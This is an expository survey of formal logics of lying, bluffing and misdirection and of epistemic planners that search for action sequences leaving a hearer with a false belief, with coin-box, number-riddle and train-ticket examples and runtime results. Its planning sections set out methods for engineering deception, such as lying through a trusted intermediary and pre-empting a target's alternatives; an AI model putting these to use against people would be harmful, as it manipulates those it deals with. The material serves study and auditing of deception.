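The definition C_ab p ∧ B_a ¬p is a good starting point for checking what somebody said. It requires evidence only of the statement and the speaker's belief, and it includes bald-faced lies. Jokes and fiction have to be excluded by other means. If the finding will be used to blame the speaker, it makes sense to add back the intention to deceive and use Mahon's broader version, so that the crime boss's statement still counts as a lie.

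Someone planning to mislead an opponent, or trying to protect a hearer from such a plan, is more concerned with the result. The relevant definition is then deception, which requires that the hearer's belief is false and that an action of the other agent caused it. The definition should cover misdirection as well as speech. The half-truth is more useful for advertising and professional advice, where every sentence may be true, but applying it requires a model of what the audience will infer by default. Withholding is useful where there is an agreed list of things to disclose. The logic of influence suits cases like the drug-selling bot, where the harm comes from what the hearer then does.

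A definition can also help in deciding how far to trust someone. Sakama and colleagues propose that an agent should prefer half-truths to withholding, withholding to bluffing, and bluffing to lying. If agents follow this rule, one caught telling a half-truth may still be trustworthy enough not to lie, whereas one caught lying might do any of the four. The ranking depends on the form of the communication and ignores the harm it does. It therefore treats John, whose half-truth about his job at a failing company may lead Mary to marry him, as behaving better than a husband who falsely says he likes his wife's new dress.

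## Modelling what a lie does to the hearer's beliefs

To find out what a lie does to the people who hear it, we have to treat it as an event and compute the update. The logic that van Ditmarsch presents in *The Ditmarsch Tale of Wonders* does this for three kinds of announcement. They differ only in what the speaker a believes about p when she announces it:

- truthful: B_a p
- lying: B_a ¬p
- bluffing: ¬B_a p ∧ ¬B_a ¬p

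A truthful announcement can be false, since the speaker may be mistaken. Van Ditmarsch deliberately leaves the intention to deceive out of his definition of lying, so bald-faced lies count as lies. He considers requiring that the hearer find the lie believable, but decides against it because a speaker may not know whether her hearer will believe her.

### The lie about the coin

In the coin example, A has looked into the box and seen tails while B and C watched. The model has two worlds, t′ (tails, the actual one) and h′ (heads). Only A can tell them apart. A now tells B and C, "It's heads."

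The lie needs its own event, which can occur when the coin lies tails up and which the hearers mistake for something else. *On the Logic of Lying*, by van Ditmarsch, van Eijck and colleagues, shows that an event model cannot work if its only event has the precondition that the coin lies heads up. That precondition is false at the actual world, so product update removes the actual world.

Van Ditmarsch's event model has three events, *truth*, *lie* and *bluff*, with the three preconditions above. A knows which of them she is performing, so her arrows run from each event to itself. B and C take her to be sincere, so their arrows run from all three events to *truth*. Two worlds and three events give six pairs:

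| Old world | *truth* (A believes heads) | *lie* (A believes tails) | *bluff* (A has no view) |
|---|---|---|---|
| t′ (actual) | discarded | survives as t″, the new actual world | discarded |
| h′ | survives as h″ | discarded | discarded |

B used to have arrows from t′ to both worlds. An arrow from t″ back to itself would require one from *lie* to *lie*, which he does not have. He does have one from *lie* to *truth*, so his only arrow from t″ leads to h″, and so does C's. A's only arrow from t″ leads back to t″. At t″, therefore:

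- B_B heads is true, because the coin lies heads up at h″.
- B_B B_A heads is true, because at h″ A's only arrow leads back to h″.
- B_A tails is true, so A has not been taken in by her own lie.
- B_A B_B heads is true, so A believes that the lie has worked.

Every agent's arrows from h″ lead back to h″, so B also believes that all three agents commonly believe heads. The formula B_B heads ∧ B_A tails now holds, and no truthful action in the coin domain could make it true.

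The update itself only makes B believe that A believes heads. B also comes to believe heads because he watched her look at the coin, so her belief about it is correct in every world he considers possible. If he thought she might have misread the coin, he would still consider possible a world in which it lies tails up and she believes heads, and he would not be convinced. A successful lie therefore requires the hearer to trust the speaker's competence as well as her sincerity. The event model represents his trust in her sincerity, but his trust in her competence must already be in the epistemic model.

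### Liars outside the model

In the simplest logics of announcement, the speaker is not one of the agents. Van Ditmarsch compares such speakers to a god, whose every announcement is true, and a devil, whose every announcement is false. An outside speaker knows which world is actual, so the precondition for her lying that p is ¬p. She cannot bluff, because she always knows whether p is true. Adding her to the model as an agent whose arrows lead from each world only to itself gives the same results.

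A's lie cannot be modelled as an outsider's lie that A believes heads, although the equivalent approach works for truthful announcements. An outsider's announcement changes the arrows of every agent in the model, including A. Her only arrow from t′ leads back to t′, where she does not believe heads, so the update removes it. She then has no arrows from t′ and believes everything, including her own lie. The three-event model avoids this by giving the speaker different arrows from her hearers.

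An outside liar is enough to model an anonymous rumour, where nobody needs to track what the source believes. If people lie to each other in turn, the liars must be agents in the model.

### Hearers who cannot believe the speaker

Now suppose B glimpsed the coin earlier and believes it lies tails up. He also believes that A has seen it properly, and so believes tails too. When she says "heads", the update keeps only his arrows to worlds where she believes heads. He has no such arrows, so, like Alice with her office door, he ends up believing everything, including that A lied and that she did not. Van Ditmarsch's first logic therefore models credulous hearers, who accept what they hear even when it makes their beliefs inconsistent.

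B can also get into this state without disbelieving what A says. Suppose A never looked into the box, everyone knows this, and she bluffs by saying "heads". B has no view about the coin, so her statement doesn't contradict his beliefs about it. But she does not believe heads in any world he considers possible, so he again loses all his arrows.

A *sceptical hearer* rejects news that contradicts his beliefs. Van Ditmarsch models such a hearer by splitting each of the three events into two versions, one for a hearer who considers p possible and one for a hearer who already believes ¬p. In the first version, the hearer takes the speaker to be truthful, as before. In the second, he keeps his belief in ¬p and leaves open which kind of announcement he has heard. The speaker's arrows connect the two versions of each event, because she may not know whether he believed her.

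B glimpsed tails and now goes on believing tails. He also concludes that A lied, since he thinks she saw the coin. If he thought she had misread it, he would conclude that she was mistaken. This is sensible, but the repair does not help with the obvious bluff. B considers heads possible there, so the update keeps only the worlds in which A is truthful, and again he has none. Van Ditmarsch's condition checks whether B could believe p, when it should check whether he could believe that A believes p.

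A *revising hearer* accepts what she is told and gives up any beliefs that conflict with it. This requires a plausibility model, in which each agent ranks the worlds she has not ruled out. She believes what is true in the most plausible of these worlds and knows what is true in all of them. She also ranks events by plausibility. In van Ditmarsch's model, hearers rank truthful announcements above bluffs and bluffs above lies. An update pairs worlds with events. A pair with a more plausible event always ranks higher, and the old ranking of worlds only decides between pairs whose events are equally plausible.

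Suppose B ranks t′ above h′ because of his glimpse. When A says "heads", the surviving pairs are (t′, *lie*) and (h′, *truth*). B ranks *truth* above *lie*, so he ranks the second pair higher and believes heads. He still considers the first pair possible, but less plausible. If he later sees that the coin is tails up, he will conclude that A lied to him, and his beliefs will stay consistent. When A bluffs without having looked, only pairs with *bluff* survive, so B realises that she is bluffing and remains undecided about the coin.

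| B's situation when A says "heads" | Credulous B | Sceptical B | Revising B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No view; believes A has looked | believes heads | believes heads | believes heads |
| Believes tails; believes A has looked | believes everything | believes tails, and that A lied | believes heads |
| No view; believes A has not looked | believes everything | believes everything | no view; believes A is bluffing |

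The revising hearer is the only one of the three who stays consistent in every row.

### How good the repairs are

This keeps B's beliefs consistent, but he believes A too readily, because the ranking of events always overrides the ranking of worlds. When she says "heads", he believes her however confident he was in what he saw, unless he had ruled heads out altogether. If she then says "tails" and after that "heads" again, he believes her latest statement each time, and also that she lied to him earlier. One of van Ditmarsch's introductory examples is the film *The Invention of Lying*, whose characters are just as easy to fool, believing a man as he asserts something, denies it and asserts it again. Van Ditmarsch acknowledges that his agents can detect lies but do not adapt after detecting them.

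Epistemic planners usually work with a single epistemic model that has no rankings. Thielscher and Son (2026), in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems*, observe that there is no established theory of how to update such a model when a belief turns out to be false. They adapt two sets of conditions that logicians use to judge belief revision. The first, due to Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson, covers single revisions. For example, an agent should come to believe the news, and if it is compatible with her old beliefs, she should keep them and draw the consequences. The second, due to Darwiche and Pearl, covers sequences of revisions. For example, if the latest news contradicts the previous news, everyone's beliefs should end up as if the previous news had never arrived.

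If the news contradicts what an agent believes, Thielscher and Son's first operator replaces the whole model with one in which nobody believes anything except logical truths and the news. For example, whispering "heads" to B when he believes tails would wipe out all of C's beliefs about the world. The operator still meets all the adapted conditions for single revisions, which shows how little those conditions demand. Thielscher and Son themselves call it too drastic for practical use.

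Their second operator changes B's beliefs less. If B believes tails and hears "heads", the operator turns the coin over in each world he considers possible and leaves C's beliefs unchanged. If B considers both heads and tails possible, it removes his tails worlds, as the standard update does. It also meets all the conditions for single revisions, but meets some of the conditions for sequences of revisions only in special cases.

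A third operator turns the coin over whether or not B has an open mind. Thielscher and Son state that it satisfies every condition, but this appears to be wrong. Suppose B does not know which way up the coin is, but believes that a prize is in the red box if the coin is heads and in the blue box if it is tails. On hearing "heads", he should conclude that the prize is in the red box. The operator instead changes the world with tails and the blue box into one with heads and the blue box, so he draws no conclusion about the prize. This is a serious fault in a model of deception, because people often lie so that the hearer will infer something further from the lie.

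A larger gap is that the adapted conditions concern only what agents believe about the facts. They do not require B to believe that A believes heads, or that C heard the announcement too. Thielscher and Son make revision private in all three of their operators and leave conditions on beliefs about beliefs to future work. Their results therefore help to compare ways of modelling a whispered lie, but they do not settle how hearers should revise their beliefs when A lies to B and C together.

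Sometimes a deceiver only wants people to doubt the truth. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues describe how the tobacco company Philip Morris, through a hired intermediary, founded a fake citizens' group in 1993 to discredit a report on passive smoking. Belardinelli and Zhang prove that plausibility updates cannot model even a simple case of this kind. Bob tells Alice that her office door *might* be open, and she stops believing that it is shut without coming to believe that it is open. This requires the two possibilities to end up tied in plausibility. But if the relevant events are equally plausible, Alice keeps her old ranking, and if they are not, one possibility ends up above the other. Copying the worlds does not help, because a tie would require an endless series of ever more plausible copies.

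Their alternative works on ordinary epistemic models. If Alice believes that the door is shut, the hedged announcement gives her arrows to every world in the model where it is open, and otherwise it changes nothing. This makes her doubt that the door is shut, but it can also remove unrelated beliefs. For instance, if some of the newly accessible worlds differ from her old ones in whether she left the lights on, she loses her belief about the lights too.

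### Lies about beliefs

So far A has lied about a coin, and nothing she says changes the coin. Lies about what people believe are harder to analyse, because telling such a lie can change whether it is true.

Suppose A lies to an undecided B by saying, "The coin is heads up, and you don't believe it is." Philosophers call such sentences Moorean, after G. E. Moore. B comes to believe that the coin is heads up. Because he is aware of this belief, he cannot believe the second half of A's sentence. The lie has worked, but a definition of success that required the hearer to believe the whole sentence would count it as a failure. Van Ditmarsch therefore does not impose this requirement for sentences about beliefs.

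His main example is a riddle that goes back to 1953. Anne and Bill each hear a natural number whispered to them, and both know that the two numbers are one apart. Anne's is 2 and Bill's is 3. Writing Anne's number first, the possible worlds that matter form a chain:

(0,1) — Bill — (2,1) — Anne — **(2,3)** — Bill — (4,3) — Anne — (4,5) …

The name between two worlds is that of the person who cannot tell them apart. In the honest version of the conversation:

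1. Anne says she does not know Bill's number. She would know it if she had 0, so this rules out (0,1).
2. Bill says he does not know Anne's number. He would now know it if he had 1, so this rules out (2,1).
3. Anne says she knows Bill's number, because only (2,3) is left for her.
4. Bill says he knows Anne's number. If she had 4, she could not have made her last statement.

Now suppose Anne starts with a lie, saying "I know your number." This would be true only at (0,1), so Bill, who has 3 and knows that she has 2 or 4, knows it is false. If he is credulous, he loses all his arrows. If he is sceptical, he keeps his beliefs about the numbers, but her attempt to lie suggests that she has 2. With 4, she would have known that he would not believe her. With 2, she thought he might have 1, in which case he would have believed her and wrongly concluded that she had 0. Van Ditmarsch draws this conclusion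 informally. The sceptical update gives Bill the beliefs about Anne's beliefs that the argument requires, but he remains formally undecided between 2 and 4, because working out why she would lie requires a theory of what she wants.

In van Ditmarsch's other scenario, Anne honestly says that she does not know Bill's number, and Bill then lies by saying, "I know your number." Anne thinks he has either 1 or 3, and he could know her number only if he had 1. She therefore believes that he has 1 and announces, "I know your number." She is sincere but mistaken. Bill learns that she has 2, because if she had 4, she would have realised that he was lying. Her reply has therefore made his earlier claim true.

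In the formal version, the last step is valid only if the announcement also requires Anne's beliefs to be consistent. If Anne had 4 and were credulous, Bill's lie would have left her believing everything, including that his number was 3 and that it was 5. She would then trivially satisfy "I know your number", and Bill would learn nothing from hearing her say it.

*True Lies* (Ågotnes, van Ditmarsch and Wang, 2018) studies falsehoods that become true simply because somebody announces them. The liar is not one of the modelled agents, so a lie is just a false announcement. Suppose a coin is tails up, B is undecided about it, and the liar tells him, "Either the coin is heads up or you believe it is." Both halves are false. Of the two worlds B considers possible, the sentence holds only in the one with heads, so he comes to believe heads. That makes the second half true, and therefore the whole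 sentence, although the coin is still tails up and B now has a false belief about it.

Other sentences become true only because they make the hearer's beliefs inconsistent. If the liar says "You believe the coin is heads up", an undecided B can tell that this is false. A credulous B loses all his arrows and so believes everything, including that the coin is heads up. Ågotnes and colleagues therefore treat believable true lies as a separate class, in which the hearer considers it possible that the sentence is true. Anyone checking a statement about beliefs should evaluate it in the model as it was before the statement, because a later check can mistake a lie for a truthful statement.

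A lie can also come true because people act on it. In another of their examples, two friends are undecided about going to a party, and each hears the false news that the other is going. Both then decide to go. Changing the friends' beliefs is not enough to make the lie true, so the model needs further events whose postconditions change the facts. They contrast this example with the legend of the Chinese general Pang Juan, who found the words "Pang Juan dies under this tree" carved on a tree. He lit a torch to read them, which revealed him to the soldiers waiting in ambush. The carving became true, but he would have lit the torch to read any other text, so the content of the lie played no part in making it true.

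### Misdirection

A magician can deceive an audience without speaking by controlling what people look at and what they think they saw. Icard and Fervari add observation to the logic to model this. The atom o_b p means that b observes p, and o_b ¬p means that b observes that p is not the case. Both can be false, but they cannot both be true. Observing p does not imply that p is true, since there are illusions, and it does not imply believing p. For example, a woman lost in thought at a window may have a parrot in full view and form no belief about it.

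Noticing the parrot, rather than just having it in view, takes attention, and Icard and Fervari treat showing someone something as directing her attention. The earlier logic they build on has a symbol for attention, but they replace it with one for observation. Their logic therefore represents what the audience sees and believes as a result of misdirection, but not the shift of attention that causes this.

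They describe four kinds of action, since an agent can tell or show, either genuinely or deceptively. Deceptive telling is much like the lies above. Deceptive showing involves two events. In the event that actually occurs, the facts stay the same and the performer sees them correctly, but the spectators' observations change. In the event the spectators believe is occurring, the facts change too.

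In the French Drop, a magician holds a coin in her left hand, pretends to pass it to her right, and keeps it hidden in her left palm. The audience starts out unsure whether the coin is in her left hand, her right hand or neither. After the fake pass, the coin is in her right hand in every world that the spectators consider possible, and they think they see it there. In the actual world it has not moved. Each spectator now has a false belief, although nobody has made a false statement. By making them believe that the coin is in her right hand, the magician also keeps them from believing that it is in her left, much as someone who lies that p also withholds ¬p.

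The formal model gives the wrong result when the magician finally opens her left hand, which should correct the spectators' beliefs. Because of the fake pass, they believe that she too sees the coin in her right hand. But the definition of genuine showing keeps only worlds in which she does not observe the opposite of what she shows. None of the spectators' worlds meets this condition, so they lose all their arrows and end up believing everything. Icard and Fervari acknowledge that updates in their logic can make beliefs inconsistent, but set the problem aside as standard in dynamic epistemic logic. It is a limitation for modelling tricks, because most tricks end by contradicting what the audience believes.

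### What the account leaves out

None of these updates represents the speaker's intention. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues suggest representing it with a second set of arrows for what an agent prefers, independent of the arrows for belief, but they do not develop the idea. Even the speaker's agency is only implicit, because the *lie* event requires that A believes tails, and it changes B's and C's beliefs, but it does not specify that A is the one who acts. The same event model would describe someone else playing B and C a recording of A's voice. Van Ditmarsch mentions middlemen in security protocols as a case where this matters.

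Belief in these models has no degrees, because a plausibility ranking orders worlds without measuring how far apart they are. B cannot become a little more confident of heads when C confirms it, and if he already believes A, hearing her repeat the lie five times does not change his beliefs about the coin any further. These logics therefore cannot model propaganda that works by repetition or by having several apparently independent sources agree.

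The model also omits the hearer's reasons for trusting the speaker, such as her record, what she stands to gain, or how easily he could check her claim. B believes A because the modeller drew his arrows to *truth* or ranked that event first. Van Ditmarsch and colleagues also analyse the game of Liar's Dice, where the rules permit false claims and so no player believes what another says. The same words from the same speaker would change a credulous hearer's beliefs but not a Liar's Dice player's, so a prediction about a real hearer is only as reliable as the evidence about whom he trusts.

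## Searching for a plan that produces a false belief

A's lie about the coin fools B only if he is listening and has no reason to reject what she says. A planner can discover conditions like these automatically. Its input is a description of what each agent can do and who would notice, and it searches for a sequence of actions that leaves somebody with a false belief. This turns the question "could this agent, with these actions, make that one believe something false?" into an instance of the plan existence problem. Posing and answering it takes six steps:

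1. List the agents and the relevant facts.
2. List the actions, with their preconditions and effects, and say who notices each one.
3. Write down what is true at the start and what everyone believes.
4. Write the false belief as a goal formula.
5. Run the search.
6. Read the plan, if the search returns one.

*Planning in Multi-Agent Domains with Untruthful Announcements* (Pham, Son and Pontelli, 2023) presents EFP3.0, a planner for domains in which agents can lie and bluff. The paper's main example is a variation on Baral and colleagues' locked coin box, in which the coin is tails up. A is looking at the box, but B and C are not. A wants to learn which face is up and to make B and C believe the opposite.

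### Describing the coin room

The input language is an extension of mA*, the action language that Baral and colleagues developed. It has actions that change facts, actions that reveal facts to whoever performs them, and announcements. In mA*, the main parts of the coin room look roughly like this, with the acting agent in angle brackets:

```
initially tails
signal_B⟨A⟩ causes looking_B
open⟨A⟩ executable has_key_A
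open⟨A⟩ causes opened
peek⟨A⟩ executable opened
peek⟨A⟩ determines tails
say_heads⟨A⟩ announces heads
B aware of peek⟨A⟩ if looking_B
B observes say_heads⟨A⟩ if looking_B
```

In mA*, an agent is a full observer of an action if its "observes" condition holds, a partial observer if its "aware of" condition holds, and oblivious if neither does. These conditions are ordinary facts, so actions can change them. Signalling to B makes *looking_B* true, and B then notices what A does at the box. EFP3.0 builds the event models from the "observes" and "aware of" statements, so the modeller does not have to draw the arrows between events by hand.

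EFP3.0 can use any listed action in a plan, whoever performs it. If the list includes B's actions, the plan may rely on B looking away at a convenient moment. Listing only A's actions limits the search to plans that A could carry out alone.

The initial beliefs need restrictions too, because infinitely many epistemic models can fit the same description. EFP3.0 uses an existing method that builds S5 models, in which nobody starts with a false belief. Any false belief in the final model must therefore come from the plan. This is convenient for detecting deception, but it means EFP3.0 cannot start with a hearer who is already mistaken and check whether A could keep him that way.

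The goal needs some care. If A could turn the coin over, she could make B and C believe heads by turning it in front of them, and they would be right. The formula therefore has to say that the belief is false:

tails ∧ B_A tails ∧ B_B heads ∧ B_C heads

Pham and colleagues give a five-step plan in which A signals to B, signals to C, opens the box, peeks inside, and announces that the coin lies heads up. The signals ensure that B and C will hear the announcement. The peek gives A her own belief about the coin, without which the announcement would be a bluff.

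This is an outsider's plan, because A cannot know that heads is the false answer until she peeks. The outsider's view is more cautious for an auditor because it includes everything A could bring about, but it also includes plans that would take extraordinary luck, such as opening a combination lock by guessing the number on the first try.

### The six-event lie

Van Ditmarsch's event models handle sceptical hearers by splitting each event into two versions. EFP3.0 instead attaches conditions to the arrows. An agent's arrow from one event to another applies only at worlds where its condition holds, so the same event model can cover listeners who believe A and listeners who do not. When A lies that p, the model has six events:

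| Event | Precondition | Who thinks it may be happening |
|---|---|---|
| *lie* | A believes ¬p | A, and listeners who believe that A believes ¬p |
| *reject* | ¬p | listeners who believe ¬p, or who believe that A does |
| *accept* | p | listeners who do not believe ¬p |
| *murmur-false* | ¬p | partial observers |
| *murmur-true* | p | partial observers |
| *nothing* | none | agents who notice nothing |

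The names are informal, and the last column describes the arrows from *lie*, the event that actually occurs. Partial observers consider both *murmur* events possible because they notice an announcement without learning whether p is true.

The coin room has two worlds after the peek, t′ (tails) and h′ (heads). B is listening, has no view about the coin, and does not believe that A believes tails, so only his arrow to *accept* applies. That event requires heads, so h′ is the only world he still considers possible, and he believes heads. The same happens to C. A's arrows lead to *lie* and *reject*, which both require tails at t′, so she still believes tails.

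A listener who already believes tails keeps that belief. A listener who has no view but thinks A is lying has arrows to both *accept* and *reject*, so he stays undecided. EFP3.0 has a similar event model for bluffs, which fixes a fault in van Ditmarsch's sceptical update. Under that update, B ends up believing everything if A says "heads" when he knows she has not looked. In EFP3.0, he stays undecided about the coin.

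But EFP3.0 chooses between these two event models according to what A actually believes, which B cannot see. Suppose A opens the box and peeks while B is looking elsewhere, then signals to him and falsely announces heads. B thinks she doesn't know which face is up, so he should treat her announcement as a bluff. Because A does have a belief, EFP3.0 uses the event model for lies, where B resists only if he believes tails or believes that she does. He therefore believes heads. If A had not peeked, B would have had the same beliefs and heard the same announcement, but he would have stayed undecided.

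The published plan avoids this problem because B watches A peek. However, the secretive version also has five steps and works equally well under EFP3.0's rules.

### How long the search takes

EFP3.0 keeps a queue of states. It removes one and tests whether the goal holds there. If not, it applies every executable action and adds the resulting states to the queue. With breadth-first search, it examines all one-step plans, then all two-step plans, and so on, so the first plan it finds is as short as possible.

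Pham and colleagues tested EFP3.0 on an ordinary quad-core computer with a limit of one hour per task. They added lies to standard benchmark domains, and the goals in these versions require some agents to have false beliefs. In Grapevine, agents move between rooms and share secrets with whoever is in the same room. In Selective Communication, agents in neighbouring rooms can also hear. In Collaboration and Communication, agents look for boxes along a corridor and tell one another where the boxes are.

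| Domain with lies | Possible actions | Steps in shortest plan | Breadth-first search | With heuristic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin in the box, 3 agents | 24 | 4 | 0.56 s | 0.15 s |
| | | 5 | 4.52 s | 1.00 s |
| | | 6 | 35.73 s | 1.34 s |
| Grapevine, 3 agents, 2 rooms | 42 | 2 | 4.15 s | 1.28 s |
| | | 3 | 77.11 s | 1.76 s |
| | | 4 | 2,012.80 s | 3.41 s |
| Selective Communication, 9 agents, 11 rooms | 25 | 10 | 902.84 s | 3.54 s (13 steps) |
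| Selective Communication, 7 agents, 4 rooms | 11 | 8 | 46.60 s | timed out |
| Collaboration and Communication, 2 agents, 3 rooms | 24 | 7 | 1,349.77 s | timed out |

In the coin domain, each extra step in the plan multiplies the search time by about eight. At that rate, finding a nine-step plan would take about five hours. The time grows faster in Grapevine, because more actions are available at each step. In a larger version of Grapevine with 72 possible actions, EFP3.0 took three minutes to find a two-step plan and ran out of time on the next task, which needed a three-step plan.

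The heuristic version first examines the states that satisfy the most parts of the goal. This made it almost 600 times faster on the hardest Grapevine task in the table. But of the 31 tasks with lies that breadth-first search solved, the heuristic version timed out on nine and returned an unnecessarily long plan on four. It also timed out on both coin tasks in which the goal was a false belief about another agent's beliefs. Breadth-first search solved those in 0.71 and 7.03 seconds.

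Pham and colleagues attribute these failures to the heuristic being inadmissible, meaning it can overestimate the distance to the goal. Inadmissibility explains the long plans better than the timeouts. Deception often needs preparation, such as signalling to B or opening the box. These steps satisfy no part of the goal, so the heuristic does not favor them. A state can also satisfy most of the goal but leave the rest unreachable. There can be infinitely many such states, so the search may never return to a more useful one.

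### Trust and changes of mind

In EFP3.0, a listener's response to a lie depends on his beliefs about p and about what the speaker believes, but he cannot trust one speaker more than another. *Multi-agent Epistemic Planning with Inconsistent Beliefs, Trust and Lies* presents a framework that includes trust relations between agents and handles inconsistent beliefs. It is implemented in an earlier EFP planner.

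Trust changes which plans work. Suppose B trusts C but not A. Lying to B directly will fail, but A could lie to C, who would then sincerely pass the false news on to B. Nobody in this plan lies to B, so checking only the statements B heard for sincerity would reveal nothing wrong. In EFP3.0, this route has no advantage over a direct lie, because B would believe A anyway.

Planners also differ in how agents respond to information that contradicts a firm belief. In EFP3.0, listeners keep the belief. Wan, Fang and Liu's *A general multi-agent epistemic planner based on higher-order belief change* (2021) presents MEPK, a planner that works in KD45 and has agents revise their beliefs, including beliefs about other agents' beliefs. If B believes tails, a single false message that he accepts could change his mind under revision, whereas in EFP3.0 A would first have to undermine his belief some other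 way. Pham and colleagues note that MEPK has no untruthful announcements, so neither planner covers both lies and hearers who change their minds.

### A common language for epistemic planners

These planners are hard to compare because most of them accept different kinds of problem, written in different languages. *The Epistemic Planning Domain Definition Language* (Burigana and Fabiano, 2026) describes a common language, EPDDL, modelled on PDDL, which classical planners use. EPDDL covers the full semantics of dynamic epistemic logic, including false beliefs and goals about them.

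An EPDDL specification has three parts. The domain describes the actions, the problem gives the initial state and the goal, and the action type libraries define general types of action, such as public announcements or sensing that others partly notice. A domain can then declare peeking as an action of this sensing type without spelling out its events. Someone studying deception could define one type for lies to sceptical hearers and another for lies to hearers who revise their beliefs, then run the same problem with each.

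Burigana and Fabiano wrote the guideline for the first epistemic track of the International Planning Competition, held at the ICAPS conference in Dublin in summer 2026. The organisers also supplied a toolkit called plank, with a parser, a basic breadth-first planner and a validator that checks whether a plan works. They ranked planners first by the number of correct solutions, then by the range of problems they could handle, and then by time and memory use. DEPTH, a heuristic planner by Halim Djerroud, came second, according to *DEPTH récompensé lors de la première International Epistemic Planning Competition (IEPC 2026)*, a notice from Djerroud's university, UVSQ. The track covered epistemic planning in general, so this ranking is weak evidence of how well DEPTH finds deceptive plans.

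### One announcement for several hearers

The search becomes much simpler if the speaker has only one move, a public announcement, and the goals concern only facts. Hunter, Schwarzentruber and Tsang (2017), in *Belief Manipulation Through Propositional Announcements*, introduced this as the propositional announcement problem. Each hearer i has beliefs K_i, a method ∗_i of revising them, and a target belief ψ_i that the speaker has chosen for her. The problem is to find a consistent sentence φ, true or false, such that

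K_i ∗_i φ implies ψ_i, for every hearer i.

If the target beliefs are compatible, the speaker can announce them all together. The interesting cases are those where they conflict. *How Hard to Tell?* (Eiter, Hunter and Schwarzentruber, 2021) gives an example in which a judge speaks to a prosecutor and an accused person. The prosecutor believes that if there is evidence, the accused is guilty. The accused believes that if there is evidence, he is not guilty. The judge wants the prosecutor to believe "guilty" and the accused to believe "not guilty".

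Announcing "there is evidence" achieves both. Eiter and colleagues assume that hearers revise by Dalal's method, which measures the distance between two worlds by counting the facts on which they differ. On hearing φ, a hearer moves to the φ-worlds closest to those she already considered possible. There are two worlds with evidence:

| World | Distance from the prosecutor's beliefs | Distance from the accused's beliefs |
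|---|---|---|
| evidence, guilty | 0 | 1 |
| evidence, not guilty | 1 | 0 |

After the announcement, the prosecutor believes that the accused is guilty, and the accused believes that he is not. One of them must be wrong, even if the announcement is true. Checking public statements only for lies would miss this way of creating a false belief.

A single public announcement cannot produce some combinations of target beliefs. Suppose that B believes heads, C believes tails, and A wants them to swap beliefs. If the announcement leaves heads possible, B will keep believing heads, so it has to rule heads out. It also has to rule tails out to change C's belief, and no consistent sentence does both. A could make them swap by privately telling B that the coin landed tails and C that it landed heads.

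Eiter and colleagues give a procedure that finds an announcement or proves that none exists. It starts with every possible world and removes a world if it violates some hearer's target and no remaining world that meets that target is closer to her beliefs. It repeats this until there is nothing more to remove. If any worlds are left, announcing that one of them is the actual world will work.

In the courtroom, the procedure removes both worlds without evidence. The world with no evidence and no guilt violates the prosecutor's target and is already compatible with his beliefs, so no other world can be closer to them. The world with guilt but no evidence fails for the same reason with the accused. The two worlds with evidence remain, so the resulting announcement is "there is evidence". It is the vaguest announcement that works, since every other solution implies it. For the coin swap, the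 procedure removes both worlds, which proves that no announcement works.

The number of worlds doubles with each additional fact, so this procedure is practical only for small problems. With Dalal's method, it is enough to guess one world per hearer, each meeting that hearer's target, and check that she does not come to consider possible any other guessed world that violates it. Hunter and colleagues used a similar guess to show that the problem is in Σ₂ᵖ, the class of problems that can be solved by guessing an answer and checking it with a subroutine that solves NP problems. Eiter and colleagues proved that the problem is as hard as any in this class, even with two hearers. If each hearer's beliefs are given as a list of alternative situations, it becomes NP-complete.

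The difficulty depends heavily on how people revise their beliefs. Under Ginsberg's method, a hearer keeps as many of her original sentences as the news allows, with no single measure of distance. The problem is then EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases require exponential time. This is still easier than the version with nested beliefs, which is undecidable in general, but these hearers have no beliefs about the speaker, so they cannot suspect that she is lying or wonder why she chose those words.

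### From false beliefs to useful actions

Hunter and colleagues use announcements to control robots. In their example, the same announcement sends one surveillance robot to check a gate while another keeps patrolling, because the two start with different beliefs. Their program AnnB computes the announcement from the behaviour the controller wants. The robots have simple rules linking beliefs to behaviour, so AnnB only needs to find an announcement that produces the right beliefs.

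Christian (2004), in *Strategic Deception in Agents*, developed a "deception planner" that models the target's planning as well as her beliefs. The planner selects a set of true and false statements for the deceiver to communicate. If the statements work as intended, the target makes a plan for her own purposes that also achieves the deceiver's ulterior goal.

Suppose B needs a train ticket, which he can buy only at the station, and A wants him to walk into the park. The deception planner would work roughly as follows.

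1. Find a plan that B would think achieves his goal and that also achieves A's. Here, B walks to the park to buy a ticket.
2. Choose the lies that the plan needs. A tells B that a kiosk in the park sells tickets.
3. Check that B will not discover the lie too early. He will see that there is no kiosk only once he is in the park, by which time A has what she wants.
4. Look for competing plans that B would like at least as much, and undermine them. Going straight to the station is quicker, so A also tells him that its ticket office is closed.

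A search that stopped once B believed in the kiosk would miss the last two steps. B could believe A's first lie completely and still go to the station.

Christian's planner assumes that B believes what he hears and is unaware of A's ulterior goal. Christian suggests that MOUTH-OF-TRUTH, a system by Carofiglio and de Rosis, could supply the persuasion. It uses a probabilistic model of the target's beliefs to choose statements that will lead him to a false conclusion or make him doubt a true one. It also favours statements that are hard to disprove, such as a false claim to be uncertain. A planner that combined this approach with nested beliefs could take into account what B suspects about A's motives, which neither Christian's planner nor EFP3.0 does.

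### What a plan proves

A plan is easy to check by applying its updates to the initial model one at a time and seeing whether the goal formula holds at the end. This is worth doing even when the planner is reliable in principle. In Pham and colleagues' tests, EFP1.0, an earlier planner in the same family, returned wrong plans for two coin tasks that involved no lies.

If a plan passes this check, its actions lead to the false belief in the model. The agent can carry out the deception in reality only if the model is right about what she can do, who notices it and how they respond. Replaying the plan with different assumptions is therefore useful. In the coin room, the published plan also fools van Ditmarsch's sceptical hearers, who watched A peek and trust her to have seen the coin correctly. The version in which A peeks secretly doesn't fool them, because they think she doesn't know which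 face is up. Auditors should therefore take the published plan more seriously.

Replaying the plan with one step removed helps to identify the cause of the false belief. Without the final announcement, B and C remain undecided, so the false belief depends on the lie. Repeating the search without any lying actions tests whether A needs to lie at all. The plan also assumes that the other agents do not interrupt. If C had seen the coin and could warn B, the same five steps might fail. Even a robust plan shows only that A could deceive B, and is no evidence that she intends to.

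Failing to find a plan is much harder to interpret. If the search ran out of time or followed a heuristic into an unproductive part of the search space, a plan may well exist. In the competition's output format, a planner answers "null" whenever it finds no solution, whether it proved that none exists or gave up. EFP3.0 is supposed to report failure when its queue is empty, but its published algorithm has no step for discarding states it has already examined, so if some action is always executable, the queue never empties. Discarding repeated states would help only in some domains, because others keep producing new ones. *An Undecidability Proof for the Plan Existence Problem* (Achilleos, 2026) gives a new proof that no algorithm can settle every case.

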